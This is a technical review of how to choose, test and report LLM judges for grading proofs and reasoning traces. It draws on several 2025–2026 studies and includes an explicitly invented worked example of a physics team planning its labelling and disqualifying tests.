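Part of the gain from a marking scheme comes from the judge using the same standard as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a scheme that the experts had not used, its agreement with the experts fell. The table therefore overstates how much a scheme helps a judge find errors, though this matters little to a tester who wants the judge to apply a particular scheme.

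Ma and colleagues call their best configuration ProofGrader. It gives o3 both documents and combines the marks from five runs. They also used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices and 2.48 for a simple pass-or-fail judge's choices. A pass-or-fail judge can't choose between two proofs if it passes both, but this one also had no marking scheme, so the difference isn't due to the scale alone.

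### Problems the judge can't solve

A judge that can't solve a problem is much worse at grading other models' attempts at it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 responses to 200 questions, mostly about business and finance. Three analysts labelled each response, marking it incorrect if it contained any error. The table shows each judge's Cohen's kappa with the analysts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

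| Judge | Solved: no reference | Solved: human reference | Not solved: no reference | Not solved: own answer as reference | Not solved: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o's overall kappa without a reference was 0.48, but it poorly graded the questions it had answered wrong itself. With a human reference, the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 overall. But when the judges had to pick the better of two responses, Qwen with a human reference (0.56) did worse than GPT-4o with its own answer as the reference (0.64).

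A model can write the reference answer, but a person has to check it. GPT-4o's own answers worked about as well as human ones once people had confirmed they were correct. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of 40 GPT-4-written reference answers in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent, and a wrong reference can be worse than none.

These questions have clear answers, so a judge could become much more accurate just by comparing final answers. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics test, giving judges the correct answer did not help them find bad reasoning behind right answers. A marking scheme that lists the necessary steps is probably more useful for finding such reasoning than an answer key.

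### Cheaper models

A judge with a reference solution may not need to be an expensive model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three cheap open-weight models with two frontier models on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Every judge received the reference solution and a general rubric, but not the problem's marking scheme. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

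| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa | Cost of 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default reasoning) | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |

GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were no worse than either frontier model, within a margin of five percentage points, while Gemma was measurably worse. GPT-OSS scored 87.5% in the best of its four runs, but its average of 85.1% still met the test. The frontier models' marks correlated slightly better with the experts', so these models may be safer for ranking proofs by quality.

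Cheap models fall behind when they grade without a reference. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that four open-weight models trailed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to about 10 points in balanced accuracy. They were also up to 25 points less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. Grayzel suggests that a reference solution leaves the judge with less to work out for itself. This fits the results on unsolved problems, although the two studies also used different models and pass marks.

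Naik and colleagues found that judges often accepted a flawed proof because they repeated its bad inference or filled in a missing argument themselves. They used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that prevent this. One prompt uses the judge's tendency to fill gaps by asking it to repair the proof and fail it if it needed repairs. The final system makes 12 calls using eight prompts and passes a proof if at least eight of those calls pass it.

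Judging with the 12 prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models scored with a single ordinary prompt. The team had tuned the prompts on a different benchmark, so this is a fair test of whether they transfer. But the frontier models were not tested with the 12 prompts, which might have improved their accuracy too. At Grayzel's prices, 12 calls to GPT-OSS-120B would cost about 2 cents per proof, compared with 16 cents for one call to Claude Opus 4.7.

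### Reasoning before the verdict

Small judges are much more accurate when they reason first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 3 models with their built-in thinking mode on and off. The judges picked the better of two responses, and each pair appeared in both orders. On the reasoning questions, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% and took about two and a half times the computation. Without thinking, a reference answer from a stronger model raised accuracy to only 85.7%, a rubric to 78.5% and seven worked examples to 79.2%. Rubrics worked better than thinking on safety questions, where the judge has to apply a policy.

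*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) found less benefit when judges marked solutions to competition problems. Letting a judge reason freely often made its grades less consistent and did not significantly change its agreement with humans. Reasoning in a set structure often improved agreement, especially for models already trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. The most reliable method was simply to prompt the judge to compare the solution with the reference answer, which ranked among the three best methods for all five models.

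The two results are compatible if thinking mainly helps judges that couldn't otherwise work out which answer is right. Grayzel's tests of reasoning effort also suggest the benefit depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with experts rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 84.0% with about four times as much reasoning.

More elaborate procedures did not reliably help. *Rethinking LLM Judges* found that having models debate, or prompting the judge to check its own claims, did worse than simpler methods. Ma and colleagues had judges list a proof's errors before grading it in a second call. This reduced o4-mini's average grading error from 1.37 to 1.25 points but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07.

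The best instructions also vary by model. With both documents available, strict instructions to follow the marking scheme helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini but made o3 slightly worse. Wording can matter far more without a scheme. In Naik and colleagues' tests, a strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points because it made judges reject sound proofs.

*Mixture of Graders* (2026) proposes choosing a grading method separately for each problem. Among 13 methods, the best method for a problem differed from the best overall method 76% of the time. This is weak evidence for choosing per problem, because chance alone would produce a figure of about 92% if all 13 methods were equally good. A small model trained to choose the method in advance cut the squared error by up to 27.8%, which is better evidence.

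### Panels and shared errors

Averaging several judges' marks reduces random error, but only to the extent that the judges make different errors. Suppose m equally good judges have errors with variance s, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average error adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, then divides by m²:

[ms + m(m − 1)rs] / m² = s(r + (1 − r)/m)

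If the correlation r between judges' errors is 0, averaging three judges reduces the error variance to a third of a single judge's variance, s. If r is 0.6, averaging three reduces it only to 0.73s, about the same as 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges can never bring it below 0.6s, the equivalent of 1.7 independent judges.

A panel can even be worse than its best member. If one judge has an error variance of 1, two others have 2, and all their errors are correlated at 0.6, the average of the three has a variance of 1.2. The formula also leaves out shared leniency, which averaging doesn't reduce.

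Repeated runs of one model have highly correlated errors. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a typical single run of o3 had a root-mean-square error of 1.27 points, and averaging five runs reduced it only to 1.17. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the runs' errors.

Judges of different designs can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. For the 84 wrong verdicts in which one of them, Jev, was most confident, three LLM judges gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

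A jury that took the median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member. Sending only the decision model's uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money, but was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the cut-off for uncertainty was chosen in hindsight. More expensive models made most of the same errors as cheaper ones.

The material was essays, dialogues, and chemistry and health answers, so the overlap may differ for reasoning traces. Some of the "errors" are debatable. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed about.

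#### Majority and unanimity

Grayzel chose the three cheap judges partly because their biases differed, with Gemma too generous and DeepSeek too strict. On the 200 proofs, their majority verdict agreed with experts 85.5% of the time, less often than GPT-OSS-120B alone did. The table covers all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark, and some of its figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge or rule | Leniency rate | Sound proofs failed | Agreement | Balanced accuracy |
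|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.6% | 18.8% | 87.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.2% | 11.1% | 84.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.8% | 4.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Majority passes | 16.2% | 8.8% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| All three pass | 6.8% | 22.3% | 87.9% | 85.4% |

The majority vote again had lower agreement than the best single judge, this time DeepSeek, but it had the highest balanced accuracy. Most of the proofs in this set are flawed, so plain agreement favours strict judges. The differences are small on both measures.

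Requiring all three judges to pass a proof has a clearer effect. It passed 62 fewer flawed proofs than the majority vote did, but failed 46 more sound ones. Of the 45 flawed proofs that still passed, 32 were close to passing by the experts' marks. Experts had given them a 4 or 5, while the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

The same trade-off appeared on ProofBench, where requiring unanimity rejected 41% of sound proofs and a majority vote rejected 18%. But the individual judges ranked in the reverse order, with Gemma best by kappa and DeepSeek worst, so a tester who picked the top judge from the first benchmark would have chosen badly for ProofBench.

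Much of the benefit of unanimity may come from strictness rather than from using different models. Running GPT-OSS-120B three times and passing a proof only if all three runs passed it raised the model's agreement on the 200 proofs from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%. A similar rule, counting a step as wrong if any run flags it, helped the same model on Hard2Verify.

### Training a judge

Human grades usually come without the reasoning behind them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct that reasoning in *Through the Judge's Eyes*. A reasoning model wrote up to 16 explanations for each graded item, each ending in a grade, and the team kept the first explanation whose grade matched the human's. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these explanations.

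Training on explanations along with the grades raised the model's average Kendall's tau with human grades from 0.197 to 0.281 across eight rating tasks, while training on the grades alone gave 0.191. But the model trained on grades alone also stopped reasoning before its verdict, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the content of the explanations. An explanation that reaches the human's grade also may not resemble the human's reasoning.

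Zhang and colleagues also used the explanations to rewrite the grading guidelines, which raised the average tau of four larger models from 0.316 to 0.361 without any training. Giving a strong model a clearer rubric therefore worked better than specially training a small model. The tasks covered stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses, but no reasoning traces.

### Which methods have the best evidence?

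The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they make a judge more accurate.

| Method | Evidence | Tested without a reference solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a correct reference or marking scheme | Large gains for most judges in several studies | Yes, for comparison |
| Using a model that reasons at length | Large gains over weak judges, but little from extra effort in some strong ones | Yes |
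| Requiring several passes | Fewer flawed proofs passed on two benchmarks, at the cost of failing more sound ones | Only with specialised prompts |
| Structured or specialised prompts | Gains in several studies, but the best prompt depends on the model | Yes, for specialised prompts |
| Training on reconstructed reasoning | One study, with no reasoning traces | Yes, but not on proofs |
| Combining different models | Little or no gain over the best member | Yes, but not on proofs |

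Several of the more encouraging results come only from tests in which the judge had a reference solution. These include the finding that cheap judges match frontier ones, the simple unanimity rule, the averaging of five o3 runs, and MABGrader, Ospanov and colleagues' method for choosing between possible marks. Proofs of new results have no reference solution, and the best-supported options for grading them are a strong reasoning model and Naik and colleagues' set of specialised prompts.

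## How should someone choose and test a judge for a new task?

The right judge depends on what its grades are for. Suppose a team wants to rank five models on the quality of their physics reasoning. Each model has solved the same 600 problems, which gives 3,000 traces. About 2,000 reach the right answer, and 300 of those contain flawed reasoning, although the team doesn't know this yet. (The team and all its figures are invented.)

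### Purpose, definition and shortlist

A lenient judge can still rank models correctly as long as it is about equally lenient towards every model. A developer filtering training data needs a judge that passes few flawed traces, and can usually accept losing some sound ones. Someone who wants to catch individual bad traces needs a judge with few misses and few false alarms.

The team then writes its definition of an error, and two physicists try it on 30 traces. They disagree about solutions where the model makes a mistake and later corrects it. The team rules that corrected mistakes don't count, then has the physicists label 30 new traces to test the rule. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises grading everything by hand if people can't reach substantial agreement, a kappa of about 0.6.

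Human experts should label the same outcome that the team's published figure will report. If a judge grades each step and a program turns those grades into a pass or fail, the experts need to check the final pass or fail. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most of the small decisions can be correct but still be combined incorrectly.

The team shortlists three strong reasoning models from different vendors. Two of those vendors have no model in the ranking. The team adjusts the judges' prompts using only the pilot traces. Arawjo warns that tweaking a prompt after looking at disagreements on the main labelled set, even informally, makes a judge look better than it is.

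### How many labels?

The number of flawed traces needed to estimate a detection rate follows from a standard formula, which Malhotra and Indrayan (2010) give in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*:

n = 1.96² × S(1 − S) / L²

S is the expected detection rate and L is the margin of error. For a rate of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 246. Only one trace in ten has a right answer and flawed reasoning, so the team would have to label about 2,460 random traces to find 246 of them. An exact method in Bujang (2023), *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, raises the total to 2,640 traces.

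Sampling only traces with right answers reduces the 2,460 labels to about 1,640. Also accepting a margin of 10 points reduces them to about 410, including 62 for flawed traces.

The ranking itself needs a random sample from every model. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per model, on the same problems for each, and gives a formula for how many human labels the combined human and judge grades are worth:

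effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of labelled traces per model, N is the total per model, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. If the physicists label 100 of each model's 600 traces, the result is as precise as 150 human labels when ρ² is 0.4 and 120 when it is 0.2. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using if its ρ² is below 0.2.

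Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives an equivalent formula and points out that it limits how many human labels a judge can replace. When ρ² is 0.7, matching the precision of 200 human labels still requires at least 60, however many traces the judge grades.

Even with 150 effective labels, each model's score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the team can't expect to separate models that are only a few points apart. The team also has to correct the scores, even if the judge agrees closely with the physicists. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference between equally good groups in about 37% of tests.

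The team plans to use tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model. Correcting the judge's scores using its error rates would require a more accurate judge. Under the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, that correction beats human labels alone only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity both exceed about 85%, assuming the two are equal and half the traces are sound.

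### Targeted sampling

The team can find flawed traces faster by labelling those the judges flag. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 right-answer traces are flagged by at least one of the three judges. The physicists label all 600 and find 268 flawed. They also label a random quarter of the other 1,400 and find eight more flawed traces.

Judge 1 flagged 240 of these 276 flawed traces. The physicists labelled only a quarter of the traces that no judge flagged, so each of the eight flawed traces they found in that group counts as four. This raises the total from 276 to 300 and gives Judge 1 a detection rate of 80%, compared with 87% before reweighting. The team can reweight this way only if it knows each trace's chance of selection.

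Medical researchers face the same problem when they biopsy mainly patients with abnormal scans. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which a scan's sensitivity falls from 91% to 57% after reweighting. If doctors had found one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. The team therefore needs plenty of labels from the traces that no judge flagged.

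Targeting doesn't make the detection rate itself much more precise. The margin of error here is about 7 points, no better than 950 random labels from right-answer traces would give, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few flaws that every judge missed.

A team can compare two judges' detection rates without knowing how many flaws both missed. If Judge 1 caught 240 flawed traces and Judge 2 caught 210 in the same set, Judge 1's detection rate is 14% higher. The team can also sort traces by the exact combination of verdicts. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of cervical cancer screening, reweighted biopsy results within each of the eight possible combinations of results from three tests.

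### Tests that can rule out a judge

High overall agreement doesn't show that a judge catches rare flaws. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that models checking a grammar benchmark agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of items, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But the models caught only 9–20% of the flawed items, while one person caught 47%.

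The team therefore tests for the failures described in earlier sections. No study has established exact limits for these tests, so the 10% in the table is the team's own tolerance.

| Test | Disqualifying result | Uses it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Grade right-answer traces without supplying the answer | The judge passes more than 10% of the flawed ones | Filtering, catching bad traces |
| Plant a false step in a sound trace and keep the final answer | It flags altered copies hardly more often than originals | All |
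| Delete a necessary step | It flags shortened copies hardly more often than originals | Filtering and catching bad traces; ranking too, if some models skip more steps |
| Swap the order of two traces | Verdicts change much more often than when the same order is repeated | Relying on single comparisons; ranking too, if one position nearly always wins |
| Supply a false reference answer | Its verdict on the steps usually follows the answer | Any use with an unchecked answer key |
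| Compare leniency towards each model | The differences are large enough to reorder the models | Ranking |

The team grades traces one at a time, so it reverses the score options in the rubric instead of swapping traces. It also decides to grade answer-blind, because nobody has checked its answer key. The remaining results are:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed right-answer traces caught | 80% | 70% | 65% |
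| Copies with a false step flagged | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Copies with a deleted step flagged | 20% | 46% | 41% |
| Unaltered originals flagged | 12% | 9% | 10% |
| Leniency rate, lowest to highest of the five models | 8–41% | 26–34% | 22–50% |

Judge 1 catches the most flawed traces but is a poor choice for the ranking, because it is far more lenient towards one model than another. The team chooses Judge 2. All three judges pass too many flawed traces to be used for filtering training data.

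Judge 2's leniency may still vary between models. With about 55 flawed traces per model, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the test can't rule out differences that would affect a close ranking. Smaller samples leave much more uncertainty. *ProactBench* (2026) acknowledges that about four labelled items per combination of model and test condition are too few to estimate a judge's agreement with people for each model.

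### Conditional Accuracy Profiles

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to report such differences. It splits a judge's accuracy on pairs of answers into eight parts. Four cover different kinds of error: invented facts, reversed logic, overclaiming, and leaving out an essential condition. Three test whether the judge still picks the right answer after a change in style, length or order. The last tests whether the judge's explanation identifies the real error when its verdict is correct.

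For the three robustness tests, the judge must be right both before and after the change, because a judge can be consistently wrong. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of pairs but was right in both on only 61.0%.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,092 flawed answers to questions in medicine, law, science and other fields, each with one planted error, to measure all eight parts on the same material. Of seven judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy (97%) but was right on only 86% of pairs with an omission. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest (71%) but was right on 95% of those pairs.

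GPT-4o-mini may have picked the complete answers partly because they were longer, so this result doesn't necessarily mean it is better at noticing gaps. It was also the judge most easily swayed by padding, and deleting a condition usually makes an answer shorter. The physics team could check for this by replacing a necessary step with harmless text of the same length.

The results also depend on which model plants the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new flawed answers to 200 of the questions, judges' accuracy fell by up to 40 points on invented facts, even though an automatic check rated the two sets of errors as equally subtle. The judges' ranking stayed much the same in most conditions, but not for omissions. A fixed pass mark on planted errors therefore means little by itself, and testers should compare judges on the same set of errors.

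The profiles cover only pairwise judging, and the flawed answers are mostly short explanations. The team can still use the error categories by inserting each kind of error into its own physics traces and grading each copy separately.

### When to trust a single verdict

A profile describes a judge's average behaviour, which may not help someone deciding whether to accept one particular verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate that risk without human labels. Their method, SCUR, uses a panel of judges and the probability that each assigns to its verdict. It fits a statistical model to those probabilities and calculates three warning signs:

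- **Uncertainty (U):** the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
- **Mismatch (C):** judges are unsure, or their confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict.
- **Sensitivity (S):** changes to the prompt, such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric, would probably shift the verdict.

SCUR converts each sign to a percentile between 0 and 1 by comparing it with other unlabelled items, then combines the three:

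risk = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3)

A single very high percentile is enough to make the risk high. In one example, every judge chose the same wrong answer. Uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but sensitivity was close to 1, so the risk was 0.97.

Ba and colleagues tested the method on five datasets covering preferences, invented facts, multiple-choice questions and instruction following. On average, the panel's majority verdict was wrong 26.9% of the time. Of the half that SCUR rated least risky, 14.7% were wrong. A much simpler measure, the uncertainty in the judges' average probability, reduced the error rate to 17.4%, so most of the benefit doesn't require the full model.

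SCUR's main advantage is finding errors that judges share. When Ba and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts with identical votes, SCUR rated the wrong one as riskier 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the simpler measure and 50% for guessing.

An error rate of 14.7% is still far too high for accepting individual traces without review, and Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. They also didn't test reasoning traces. The physics team could use the scores to choose which traces the physicists reread, as long as it keeps its random sample for correcting the ranking. The method requires access to the probabilities behind the judge's verdicts.

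### What to publish and when to test again

Arawjo's reporting checklist includes the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. It also includes how the team chose traces for labelling, who labelled them, and how well the labellers agreed. Other items are the judge's correlation with the human grades for each model, the correction method, the corrected scores with their intervals, and the effective number of labels. The physics team should add the four counts of right and wrong verdicts for each model and the results of its disqualifying tests.

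If a judge agrees with every human label, the correction treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per model, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

The team needs to repeat the tests when the judge's version or prompt changes, and it can reuse its labelled traces if it has kept them private. If the task changes or stronger models join the ranking, the physicists need to label a fresh random sample, because the mix of flaws may have changed.

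Error rates can fail to transfer even within one dataset. Li and colleagues estimated judges' error rates on their full set, then used those rates to correct the judges' accuracy on particular kinds of error. The full set was harder, and 30 of the 35 corrected figures came out above 100%.
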